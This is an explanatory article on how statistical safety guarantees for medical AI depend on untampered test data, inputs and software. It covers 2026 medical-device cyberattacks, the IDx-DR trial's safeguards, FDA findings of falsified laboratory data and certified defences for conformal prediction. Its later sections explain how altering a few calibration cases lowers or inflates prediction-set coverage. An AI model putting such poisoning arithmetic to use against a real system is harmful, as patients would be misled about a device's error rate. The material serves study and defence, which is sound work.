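# Statistical safety guarantees and tampering: what happens when test data, sensors or deployed software cannot be trusted

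## What a statistical safety guarantee says and what it takes for granted

A statistical safety guarantee is a claim that a system fails less often than some stated rate, together with a stated level of confidence in that claim. Manufacturers and regulators need such guarantees when nobody can test every case beforehand. A company that sells software for reading medical scans, for instance, cannot test it on all future patients, so it tests the software on a sample and uses the results to draw conclusions about the rest. The sample is normally a held-out test set, meaning cases that the developers used only to measure performance. The developers count the failures and use a short calculation to get an upper limit on the failure rate.

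People collected the test cases behind the count, recorded how the software did on them, and later installed a copy in a hospital, where it works on whatever images arrive from the scanners. Engineers use the word "pipeline" for the whole route from data collection, through training and testing, to the device in use. If someone without authority changes the data, the inputs or the software at any point in the pipeline, the actual failure rate can be quite different from the published one. Many of the documented examples come from medicine, where a wrong reading can injure a patient and where regulators publish their warnings.

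### Three hundred cases without a failure

Suppose developers test a program that looks for bleeding on head scans, using 300 held-out scans, each from a different patient with a confirmed bleed. A failure is a missed bleed, and the program has none. How high could its true miss rate still be?

Catching all 300 bleeds does not prove that the program's miss rate is zero, because a program that misses some bleeds could still catch these 300 by chance. If the true miss rate is *p* and the scans are independent, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. That is about 22% when *p* is 0.5%, about 5% when *p* is 1%, and roughly 0.2% when *p* is 2%. A 95% confidence bound rules out every miss rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, which here means rates above about 1%. The developers may therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the program misses no more than about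 1% of bleeds. For any large test without failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

The 95% is a property of the method. If a program's true miss rate is above 1%, a test of 300 scans will show no misses less than 5% of the time.

Now suppose that the program really missed three of the bleeds, and that someone changed those three entries to look like catches. With 3 failures in 300 scans, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.6%, the rate at which three or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1% with three failures, the developers would have needed about 770 scans. A program with a 2.5% miss rate would have three or fewer failures in about 6% of 300-scan tests, so the true record does not rule out that rate.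 The same program would have no failures in only about one in 2,000 of these tests, so anyone who trusts the altered record would confidently rule it out.

The altered file has the same 300 rows of passes as an unaltered file from a better program, so no calculation on the reported data can distinguish them.

### Sampling assumptions and integrity premises

The 1% limit depends partly on how the cases were sampled. Independence means that the outcome on one scan gives no information about the outcome on another. If the 300 scans had come from 150 patients, two each, and the program always succeeded or failed on both, the developers would effectively have had 150 cases and a limit of about 2%. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, that past and future cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers containing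 the true one with a chosen probability, relies on exchangeability. Replacing a hospital's scanners halfway through the year may violate this assumption. The sample must also represent the population in which doctors will use the program. If one patient in ten is a child, the test set contained no children, and the program misses a fifth of children's bleeds, the overall miss rate is at least 2% whatever the test showed.

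People make honest mistakes about these sampling assumptions, and statisticians know how to check for them. They can count the scans per patient, compare patients' ages in the test set with those in the clinic, or repeat the test at another hospital.

An integrity premise is a different sort of assumption, namely that nobody unauthorised has altered a given part of the pipeline. The 1% limit needs three:

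- The test data are authentic, so that the scans and the recorded outcomes are the ones the test actually produced. Deliberate alteration of data used to train, calibrate or test a model goes by the name of data poisoning.
- The inputs in use are genuine, so that the image the program receives is the image the scanner took.
- The deployed software is identical to the tested software. This includes the weights, the stored numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and the firmware, the software built into a device that runs its hardware.

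If somebody altered the test data, the 1% figure was already unsupported when the developers published it. If somebody alters scans on their way to the program, or alters the program after its test, the figure was sound when published but no longer describes what happens to patients. Repeating the test on fresh scans would probably expose the altered test data. It would not detect scans altered in use, because the repeat would use genuine scans. It would detect altered software only if the testers tested the copy installed in the hospital rather than the one in the developers' archive.

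### How an adversary differs from random error

Tampering should not be treated as random noise, like the ordinary mistakes in records, because an adversary can choose which entries to change. Suppose that the program in the 300-case example truly missed three bleeds. An adversary who changes those three failures to passes lowers the upper limit from 2.6% to 1%. If a clerk instead enters three of the 300 outcomes the wrong way round by accident, the chance that the errors fall on exactly those three scans is one in about 4.5 million. About 97% of the time, all three errors fall on passes, so the record shows six failures and the upper limit rises to about 3.9%, which makes the program look worse than it is.

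Collecting more data reduces the effect of chance but doesn't protect against tampering. In a test of 3,000 scans, a program with a 1% miss rate will miss about 30. If an adversary changes all 30 entries, the record shows no misses, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate, which is a stronger claim than before and further from the truth.

A 1% miss rate is an average over patients whose arrival has nothing to do with the program's weaknesses. Once the program is in use, someone who knows which scans it gets wrong and controls what it receives can make it fail every time without changing the program. An adversary can also react to the test, for example by waiting until testing ends to tamper with the software, or by making a change that has no effect under the tested conditions.

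Security engineers respond to this problem by writing down a threat model, a statement of what they assume an adversary can see and change. Developers who have one can still use some of the arithmetic. If they are sure that nobody could have altered more than three of the 300 entries, they can treat the clean record as if it held three failures and claim a failure rate of at most 2.6%. If the limit is ten entries, they can claim about 5.6%. But they have to set that limit from knowledge of who had access to the file, because they can't work it out from the outcomes.

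### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash can help show whether a file has changed. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing just one of the 300 entries gives a completely different one. If the hash function is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. So if the developers calculate the hash of their results on the day of the test and give the hash to an outside party, anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and check that the two match.

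A hash alone does not identify who made a file, and someone who can replace both the file and its stored hash can make the two match. A digital signature addresses both problems. The issuer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching number, the public key. To sign a file, the issuer's computer combines the file's hash with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that the file has not changed since it was signed. A device can carry the manufacturer's public key and reject any update that fails this check. A scanner could in principle sign each image when it is taken.

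Both tools detect only changes made after the file was hashed or signed. Comparing hashes will reveal a change made to the three outcomes after the developers lodged the hash. But if the person who typed in the outcomes falsified them while doing so, the false version will pass both checks. A signature is also reliable only while the private key stays secret, and it helps only on devices that check it.

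### Three grades of public evidence

Public reports about tampering differ in how much they establish, and headlines tend to blur the differences. The weakest reports show only that a device or procedure would accept an unauthorised change, and often leave open how hard the change would be to make. Reports of a demonstrated attack establish more, because researchers made the change themselves, usually in a laboratory or with a hospital's permission, and measured what followed. Their result holds under their threat model, which may give the adversary more access than a real one would have.

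An intrusion in the field occurs when someone gains unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It shows that such attackers exist and can succeed, but it does not by itself show that they altered anything or came close to reaching a device. A laboratory demonstration can be much better evidence about an integrity premise than a large and costly intrusion that reached only the accounts department's systems.

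### Intrusions at medical technology companies in 2026

Many examples come from 2026. In an August overview, the trade publication MedTech Dive noted that such attacks on device companies had been rare in previous years but that the list was now growing. That year's attacks on two large manufacturers, Stryker and Boston Scientific, affected patients.

On 11 March, an attack disrupted the worldwide computer systems of Stryker, which makes orthopaedic implants, surgical robots and emergency equipment. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that a pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed credit the same day, but that neither Stryker nor any security agency had yet confirmed an Iranian role. In its *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker said the attack hit its internal Microsoft systems and did not affect any of its products, including connected ones.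 Its main explanation was that many of the products work independently of those systems. The robot that assists with hip, knee and shoulder operations is not a connected device. Surgical plans can be loaded onto it from flash drives, and Stryker said automated checks display an error if a plan does not match the expected one. Hashes can be used to make this kind of comparison.

The attack still affected patients through the supply chain. Stryker could not ship normally, and some operations that needed custom-made implants were postponed. *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases*, from Becker's, repeated a Bloomberg report about a Boston man whose hip operation was postponed after he had already been prepared for surgery, because a Stryker representative could not deliver a bone-graft kit.

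Ambulance crews use a Stryker system called LIFENET to send heart traces to hospitals before the patient arrives. On 11 March, Maryland's emergency medical agency told hospitals that LIFENET was "non-functional in most parts of the state", as KRDO reported in a story from CNN. The next day Stryker wrote that LIFENET was working normally and that some hospitals, or the vendors of ambulance record software, might have paused transmissions themselves. Both accounts can be true, because a crew has no working link if its hospital has cut the connection, even when Stryker's servers are running. If that is what happened, hospitals or vendors interrupted the service because they doubted the connection was safe. An agency spokesperson told CNN that nobody had reported an effect on patient care and that paramedics were passing on the information by voice, according to 790 WAEB's *Iran-Linked Hackers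 Hit U.S. Medical Device Maker Stryker* (2026).

The Boston Scientific case came closer to the devices themselves. The company, which makes pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, identified an intrusion on 25 August that stopped much of its manufacturing and shipping. Its *Archived update on cybersecurity incident* (2026), dated 3 September, reported no known effect on how implants worked, and patients already enrolled in remote monitoring remained covered. But clinics could not activate the home units that send data from a newly implanted pacemaker or defibrillator to the doctor. Newly implanted heart monitors could still record abnormal rhythms once a clinic had switched them on, but they could not pair with the patient's phone, so the patient had to come in to have the recordings read. The gap lasted two weeks, and the company announced the repair on 8 September in a letter, *Cardiac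 Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026).

In other cases, the intruders seem to have reached office systems and the personal data in them. Intuitive (2026), which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, disclosed in March that a phishing attack had given an outsider access to internal business applications. It said it keeps the networks behind its robots and factories separate from these applications. An intruder had access to the corporate network of Medtronic, another pacemaker maker, from 13 to 19 April, although the company detected the intrusion on the 15th. The data at risk included Social Security numbers and health information, and Medtronic reported no effect on devices, manufacturing or care (SC Media, *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack*, 2026). Boston Scientific had a separate breach, discovered on 12 May after a fraudulent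 phone call, which exposed information on more than 177,000 people (Arghire, *Boston Scientific Data Breach Exposes 177,000 People*, 2026). The remaining cases in the table come from MedTech Dive's *Cybersecurity* page.

| Company | Reported in 2026 | What the intruders reached |
|---|---|---|
| iRhythm (heart monitoring) | 16 June | Data in applications run by third parties; the intruder demanded payment |
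| AdaptHealth (equipment supplier) | 7 July | Company systems, including patient data |
| Abbott (cancer diagnostics business) | 17 July | Information of a kind the company did not disclose |
| Cook Medical (devices) | 13 August | Some company systems; no evidence of access to sensitive data |
| Baylor Genetics (genetic testing) | 18 August | Possibly test results and Social Security numbers |
| NovoCure (cancer treatment) | 3 September | Data from more than 1,400 patient records |
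| Quest Diagnostics (laboratory testing) | 22 October | Patient records, in the company's belief |

Nearly every company said its products were unaffected. Digital Health Insights (2026) called this "true as far as it goes", pointing out that the systems the attackers reached hold patient data and support orders and deliveries. Stryker, Intuitive, Medtronic and Boston Scientific did not report that an intruder had altered test data, a patient's readings or the software on a device, so the public record gives no sign that the integrity assumptions behind their products' safety figures failed. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some dates from early in their investigations. On 3 September Boston Scientific expressed only "growing confidence" that the intruders had stayed within internal systems. When remote monitoring came back, the American Hospital Association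 (AHA) noted that the company was still investigating.

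## Who vouches for the test data: an eye-screening trial and falsified laboratory reports

Manufacturers usually pay for the tests of their own devices, so regulators need more than the company's word to trust the results. Outsiders are often brought in for this reason. In the trial of IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, separate organisations held the software, made the diagnoses and kept the records. But outsiders can falsify data too. Since 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has concluded that three outside laboratories supplied copied, falsified or otherwise invalid test results, which manufacturers then included in their applications to the agency.

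### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, costs more than 24,000 people in the United States their vision each year. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, software since renamed LumineticsCore, lets primary care clinics screen for the disease. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software checks the quality of the four images and reports whether it has detected "more than mild" disease. No doctor has to look at the images, so if the software misses a case, clinic staff may not notice.

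Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, described the study behind the FDA's decision to authorise the program. Between January and July 2017 they enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites in the United States. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing clinic staff, who had never photographed eyes, operated the camera after four hours of training.

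Each participant then had a second, more thorough examination. A certified photographer used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and made a cross-sectional scan of the retina's centre. These images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded retinal images for large clinical trials. Three readers there graded the photographs, and their majority decision was used. The trial counted the software as right when it agreed with this reference diagnosis.

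Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all procedures, and 819 of them had results that could be compared. Of the remaining 73, 40 had no completed reference diagnosis and 33 had images that the software rejected for poor quality.

| Measure | Correct results | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased participants detected) | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 75% | 85% |
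| Specificity (share of other participants cleared) | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The estimates differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model. The difference is larger for specificity, where the raw count of 556 out of 621 gives 89.5% and the published estimate is 90.7%. Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of disease, and the published estimate corrects for this.

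The trial could succeed only if its data ruled out both a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. For each measure, the researchers accepted a 2.5% risk of passing a program that was only just at the limit. They used higher targets, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, to calculate how many participants the trial needed. Abràmoff and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the program exceeded these targets too. Its estimated sensitivity and specificity did, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish with 95% confidence that the program detects 85% of cases. The statistical safety guarantee is therefore that the program misses no more than about 18% of people with more than mild disease. In the trial, it detected all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced and dangerous form.

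A standard binomial calculation shows that the program had to detect at least 161 of the 198 cases to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. It detected 173. To get this result from a failing program, someone would have had to record at least 13 misses as detections.

Abràmoff and colleagues made a related calculation for the 40 participants without a reference diagnosis, assuming that the software had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with the lower end of the interval at 76.7%, and specificity was 89.8%, so the software would still have passed. They were accounting for missing data rather than tampering, but the same worst-case method works against an adversary who can alter only a limited number of entries.

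### What each safeguard protected

IDx, the company that made the program, paid for the trial, and two of the paper's five authors, Michael Abràmoff and James Folk, listed it among their affiliations. The authors designed the study with advice from the FDA. Several arrangements kept the company away from the results:

- **A locked program.** Before the trial began, a contractor called CCR locked the software, and it did all the maintenance until the trial's database was final. The company had no access in that period. This protected the premise that the software stays the same, but only for the length of the trial: the company could not adjust the program after seeing which patients gave it trouble. CCR also held the images and results in escrow, which helped to protect the authenticity of the test data.
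- **Independent diagnoses.** The Wisconsin readers and the photographers who supplied them did not know what the software had reported. A reader who did know might settle doubtful cases in the software's favour, perhaps without meaning to. This protected the authenticity of the diagnoses.
- **Outside records.** Emmes, a contract research organisation, managed the data and audited the clinics. The software sent its results to Emmes automatically, so clinic staff did not have to copy them out. This protected the authenticity of the recorded outcomes.
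- **A fixed analysis.** The statisticians did not see the software's results during the trial, and nobody analysed the data until the analysis plan and the database were final. This prevented anyone from choosing a method because it gave a flattering answer. Abràmoff and colleagues did not name the organisation that ran the analysis, so readers can be surer that outsiders kept the data than that outsiders did the calculations.

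To know which entries to change to improve a program's score, an adversary needs both the program's answers and the correct diagnoses. The Wisconsin readers had only the diagnoses, and clinic staff and the company could not see the program's results. Emmes received both the results and the diagnoses, and CCR held results in escrow, so the published figures depend mainly on the honesty of these two contractors. FDA draft guidance advises manufacturers to keep test data away from developers.

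The independent diagnoses mattered even though nobody suspected fraud. An almost identical version of the program had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial. In the laboratory study, experts had made the reference diagnoses from the same flat images that the program analyzed, so missing disease that did not show in those images could not lower its measured sensitivity. The wider, stereoscopic photographs used for the trial's reference diagnoses could show such disease. To explain the gap, Abràmoff and colleagues also pointed to the better image quality that experienced photographers achieved and to how laboratory studies select patients.

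CCR's custody ended at the final data lock, so it gives no assurance that a copy installed in a clinic a year later is the program CCR had locked. A trial also cannot show that the images reaching that copy are the ones the clinic's camera took. Even an authorised change can make earlier trial results out of date. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports a new trial, with 626 participants, of a previously authorised program for diabetic eye disease. Its developers had modified the program to work with a cheaper handheld camera, whose images have less contrast and cover a smaller area.

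### Laboratories that copied their results

Most device testing is less elaborate than the IDx-DR trial. A company whose product will touch a patient's tissue has to show that the materials are safe, and it often pays a laboratory to do this biocompatibility testing. The laboratory may expose cells to an extract of the material and count how many survive, inject guinea pigs and look for allergic skin reactions, or implant samples in rabbits' muscles. The company includes the laboratory's report in its application to the FDA. The falsified reports that the FDA has described came from bench and animal tests of this kind, not from evaluations of AI software, but the FDA relies on outside data in much the same way when it reviews an AI device.

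On 20 February 2024, the FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* warned publicly that a growing number of outside laboratories were producing data that were "fabricated, duplicated from other device submissions, or otherwise unreliable". Many of these laboratories were in China and India. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, attributed the warning to a "growing body of evidence", according to RAPS's *FDA warns industry about potential data integrity*. The FDA did not name any laboratories at that stage. The FDA Law Blog's *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?* objected that this hurt reliable laboratories in the two countries, and that manufacturers would want to know which laboratories the FDA suspected.

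The names came later. All three laboratories are in China.

| Laboratory | FDA inspection | Warning letter | Letter concluding that data were copied, falsified or otherwise invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link (Tianjin) | February–March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | 26 February 2025 |
| SDWH, an institute of Soochow University (Suzhou) | March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | May 2025 |
| CCIC Huatongwei (Suzhou) | January 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 12 June 2026 |

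### How the FDA noticed

At Mid-Link, inspectors found that many animals in the same study had gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. The company's president and a study director agreed that this was impossible. According to the FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the director explained that when technicians could not get a steady reading from the scale, they took the previous day's weight and added to it. An internal investigation had reached a similar conclusion, yet the invented weights had gone into the final study report.

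The FDA also compared reports from different studies. In its February 2025 letter to Mid-Link, the FDA (2025) listed tests on cells with identical or nearly identical results on different dates, and groups of guinea pigs with identical sets of starting weights. A study in pigs of a product for reinforcing surgical staple lines contained implausible records of bleeding and of weight gain after the procedure.

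The FDA called the repeated results "highly improbable", and a rough calculation shows the scale for a repeated set of weights. Suppose a laboratory weighs ten guinea pigs to the nearest gram and each weight is equally likely to be any of 50 values. The chance that a second group has the same ten weights in the same order is 1 in 50^10, or about one in 100 million billion. Among 10,000 such reports there are about 50 million pairs to compare, and the chance of finding any match would be about one in two billion. Real weights are less evenly spread, which makes matches more likely, but no plausible adjustment makes coincidence a good explanation.

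The laboratories' reports were easier to check than a list of 300 scan outcomes, because they included details such as daily weights and handwritten observations as well as the final result. The FDA also receives reports from many manufacturers and can look for the same numbers in unrelated applications, while a manufacturer normally sees only the reports it has paid for. The FDA acknowledged this difficulty in its 2024 notice, but said it still expected companies to spot results that were obviously improbable or impossible.

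Staff at SDWH had found duplicated data in the laboratory's reports on cell tests, but the laboratory had not corrected those reports by the time of the inspection, according to the FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024). The FDA could not tell whether the laboratory had informed its customers. Inspectors also found that a technician had measured six samples in each group and used only five of the results, without recording a reason. Leaving out one result can turn a fail into a pass. If a test requires 70% of cells to survive, and five samples each show 72% while the sixth shows 50%, the average of all six is about 68%, which fails. Without the sixth, the average is 72%, which passes. The FDA did not establish that the technician had chosen the results to get a pass, but without a recorded reason nobody could rule it out. For some studies, the study director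 could not match the raw readings to the samples they came from.

The FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025) reports that nine of the laboratory's guinea-pig studies, under four different directors, contained photocopies of the same six pages of source data, including the observations, results and technicians' signatures. The laboratory also wrote its final reports from templates that already contained results and overall conclusions. These passages lacked the red type or brackets that marked text for staff to replace.

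Electronic records taken directly from the instruments might have exposed the false data. Hashes and digital signatures could not have, because the data were false from the start. SDWH's electronic files revealed the missing sixth result, but its quality reviewers had looked only at the transcribed figures. The IDx-DR trial avoided this weakness by sending the program's results straight to Emmes.

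The laboratories' own staff were responsible, not outside intruders. Their motive was probably commercial, since a contract laboratory is paid for delivering a report, and photocopying an old page costs less than keeping and observing animals for 26 weeks. The FDA's wording allows for carelessness as well as fraud, since it concluded that the laboratories had copied results "or created falsified or otherwise invalid data". The distinction makes little difference to a guarantee built on the data, because an animal's weight that nobody measured supports no conclusion about the device.

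### What the laboratories answered

Mid-Link replied in January 2025 that it had opened an investigation and would have an independent third party verify the findings. It asked for a meeting, but the FDA refused because the company had not answered any of its five questions, which included what had caused the anomalies and whether other studies had similar ones. The agency wrote that it had "no reason to believe that any data that you have produced are reliable".

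SDWH responded to the inspection by revising procedures, retraining staff and repeating tests, but it did not explain why the old reports contained duplicated data. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA later confronted SDWH with "highly improbable" guinea-pig data, its reply again failed to address the causes. The FDA was still reviewing two further replies, from February and March 2025, when it sent its letter that May.

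CCIC Huatongwei gave more detailed explanations, which the FDA (2026) reviewed in a 51-page letter. The laboratory attributed its data problems to "insufficient personnel awareness". Several of its rabbit studies had identical tissue findings despite testing different device components. The laboratory said that the pathologist had since resigned and could not be questioned, and that the international standard for scoring tissue was vague enough for different people to give different scores. The second explanation is weak, because a vague standard should make scores vary more, and the FDA had objected that they did not vary at all. The agency also held that the pathologist was not solely responsible, because the study director had signed the records.

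Inspectors and reviewers had also asked why so many animals had no recorded symptoms. The laboratory answered that its technicians wrote "normal" whenever they judged a symptom unrelated to the test material. The FDA rejected this practice. When technicians omit symptoms they consider unrelated, later readers cannot check that judgment. The laboratory did not dispute that it had produced anomalous data.

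### What happened to the applications

MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA issued its warning letters to Mid-Link and SDWH in September 2024, it did not plan to authorise applications that relied on their results and was assessing the effect on past applications. In May 2025 the FDA went further, announcing that it would reject all data from all studies at the two laboratories until they had dealt with the problems.

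This rule also covers studies in which nobody has found anything wrong, because the FDA can recognise a copied set of weights but has no comparable way to certify that the remaining reports are genuine. The FDA has been unable to authorise devices whose applications depend on unreliable data, and it warned that such refusals can delay patients' access to new devices and disrupt supplies. A manufacturer may be refused without having known about the falsification, but the FDA still holds manufacturers responsible for choosing their laboratories and verifying the results. It does not accept a laboratory's accreditation as a substitute for that check.

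In the latest of the three letters, sent to CCIC Huatongwei in June 2026, the FDA concluded that the quality and integrity of the laboratory's data "cannot be ensured". Al-Faruque (2026) reported the agency's action against Chinese testing laboratories in *This Week at FDA* on 26 June. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates the accompanying notice, the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, to 25 June and counts three letters linked from it. The notice repeats the 2024 advice to check outside laboratories' results independently. That advice covered performance testing, and the new version adds safety and cybersecurity testing, so manufacturers are now also expected to verify outside reports on whether a device can resist tampering.

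## Altered calibration data and the coverage of prediction sets

The falsified laboratory reports misled the FDA about products that manufacturers had already designed, but altered data can also change the product itself. Developers sometimes use a calibration set, meaning held-out cases with known answers, to choose a threshold that their program applies to every patient. Altering those cases changes the threshold and therefore the program's failure rate.

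Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Its guarantee concerns coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Researchers have proved that some versions keep their promised coverage even after limited tampering with the calibration set, but developers have to specify the limit themselves.

### Setting the threshold

In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, developers train a model first and keep the calibration cases apart from the training cases. Take a program that sorts bleeds on head scans into five types. For each scan, the model gives every type a probability. The developers have 99 calibration scans, know the true type of bleed in each, and want the program's answer to leave out the true type in no more than 10% of cases. They proceed as follows:

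1. They score each calibration scan by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true type. A score near 0 means the model favoured the right answer, and a score near 1 means it thought the right answer unlikely.
2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They take the score at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* is the error target. Here that is 0.9 × 100, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
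4. For a new scan, the program scores all five types in the same way and outputs every type that scores at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the program lists every type that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model rates a scan as 60% subdural, 25% epidural and under 15% for every other type, the prediction set contains subdural and epidural, while a clearer scan would get a set with only one type.

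Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, state the guarantee with limits on both sides:

1 − *α* ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

With 99 cases and a 10% target, coverage is therefore between 90% and 91%. The lower limit holds for any model, however bad, because a worse model gets a higher threshold and longer lists.

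### Where the proof uses exchangeability

The new scan's score, calculated for its true type, and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. The set contains the true type when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank is 90 or less. The probability of this is 90 in 100.

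The proof uses no other fact about the model or the scans. *RPP* (2026), which presents a method for detecting poisoned training samples, uses the same step in a proof, so even a tool for finding tampered data may depend on an untampered calibration set.

The 90% is an average over both patients and the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With a particular set of 99 scans, the real coverage will often be two or three percentage points above or below 90%. It may also be much lower for some kinds of patient than for others.

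Suppose an adversary alters five of the nine cases above the threshold so that they get the lowest scores in the file. The 90th smallest score in the altered file is then the 85th smallest of the true scores. Coverage falls to 85%, below the 90% promised in the developers' documents. With 99 cases, each altered case can lower average coverage by at most one percentage point. In general, *k* altered cases out of *n* can lower it by at most *k*/(*n* + 1).

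Alterations can also raise the threshold. If ten of the 99 scores rise to the maximum possible score, the threshold becomes that maximum, and the program lists all five types for every patient. Its coverage is then 100%, but its answers are useless because they never rule out a type.

Developers who are sure that nobody altered more than five cases can use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Five alterations cannot push the 95th smallest score below the true 90th, so coverage stays at 90% or more, though the lists get longer. For nine altered cases, they would have to use the largest score in the file. For ten, no score in the file is high enough, and only a set with every possible answer guarantees 90% coverage.

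*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks of this general kind that work without inside knowledge of the model.

### Guarantees for altered labels and images

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) proved a more refined version of this worst-case guarantee in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. They assume that an adversary changes at most *k* calibration cases, either by flipping their labels or by altering the images within a fixed distance of the originals. Their program uses the most cautious threshold given by any original file that such an adversary could have turned into the received one. The true original is one of these files, so coverage on unaltered future cases cannot fall below the target. The search takes only a few minutes because calibration sets are small.

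They called this the first guarantee of its kind for conformal prediction. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2025) also lists a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues among works that certify coverage after calibration poisoning, so whether this one was first depends on which results count as the same kind.

The label experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and birds.

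| Labels an adversary may flip | Coverage of the ordinary method after flipping | Coverage of the robust method after flipping | Average size of the robust sets on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Protection against two flipped labels made the sets about 15% larger. The ordinary method's coverage undoubtedly drops, but more steeply than expected. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe calibration sets of 100 to 150 cases. At that size, one altered case should lower coverage by at most one percentage point, but the table shows a drop of 2.5 points. This experiment may have used fewer cases, or the program may have rounded the ranks differently.

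Altered images are harder to handle, because the defender must work out how far a small change in an image could have moved its score. The usual tool is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their scores. This average changes only slowly as the image changes, so there is a mathematical limit on how far an alteration of a given size could have moved it. If the average is *p*, the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the alteration has size *r*, the simplest upper limit on the shifted average is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.25, an average of 0.5 could have moved to at most 0.68 for an alteration of size 0.12, and to at most 0.84 for one of size 0.25. Zargarbashi and colleagues derive tighter limits by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores rather than just their average.

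Even so, the sets grow quickly. The average set had 1.76 answers when the adversary could alter three images by up to 0.25, and 7.32 of the ten possible answers when it could alter every calibration image by that much. Coverage in the second case was 99.6%. When the adversary could alter every image by only up to 0.12, the average set had 3.17 answers. These figures include a correction for using a finite number of noisy copies, without which the guarantee is only approximate.

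### Majority votes over separate calibrations

Average coverage can stay at 90% even when one patient's result changes. Scholten and Günnemann therefore protect individual prediction sets. They assume an adversary who can add, delete or relabel a limited number of cases. Replacing an image with an entirely different one counts as one deletion and one addition.

The program divides the calibration cases into groups, calculates a threshold from each group and uses each threshold to produce a prediction set. An answer enters the final set only if enough of these sets contain it. The program assigns each case to a group using only the pixels of that case's image, so adding or removing one case affects only one group.

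In the main experiment, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were divided into 22 groups, and the target coverage was 90%. On unaltered data the coverage was 90.2% and the average set had 0.94 answers, so some sets were empty. More than 93% of the sets were guaranteed not to lose an answer when four calibration cases were altered, and more than 87% were guaranteed not to gain one when 15 were altered.

The voting rule explains the gap between four and 15. The formula requires an answer to get 18 of the 22 votes. An answer with all 22 votes still has 18 after an adversary has turned four groups against it, but a fifth group would remove it. So when more than four cases are altered, no non-empty set can be certified against losing an answer. Keeping a wrong answer out is much easier, because an answer with no votes would need 18 corrupted groups to get in.

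The prediction sets hardly grow, so the main drawback is the need for more calibration data. Each group needs enough cases to set its own threshold, so the minimum total is the number of groups multiplied by (1/*α* − 1), where *α* is the error target. For 22 groups, that is 198 calibration cases at a 10% target and 2,178 at a 1% target.

A certificate of this kind means that tampering has not removed an answer from the set, but the right answer may not have been there to begin with. Four altered cases among 1,000 can lower the ordinary method's average coverage by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The vote is useful when someone needs assurance about a particular case rather than about the average.

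Scholten and Günnemann also studied altered training data, but their certificates were much weaker against it. With four altered training images, a little over 34% of sets were certain not to lose an answer, and the average set had 3.18 answers. Altered training data do not normally break the coverage guarantee, because the calibration scores come from the finished model and so already reflect any faults the altered data caused. The exception is an adversary who knows the calibration cases and can make the model do better on them than on new ones.

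### When contamination raises coverage

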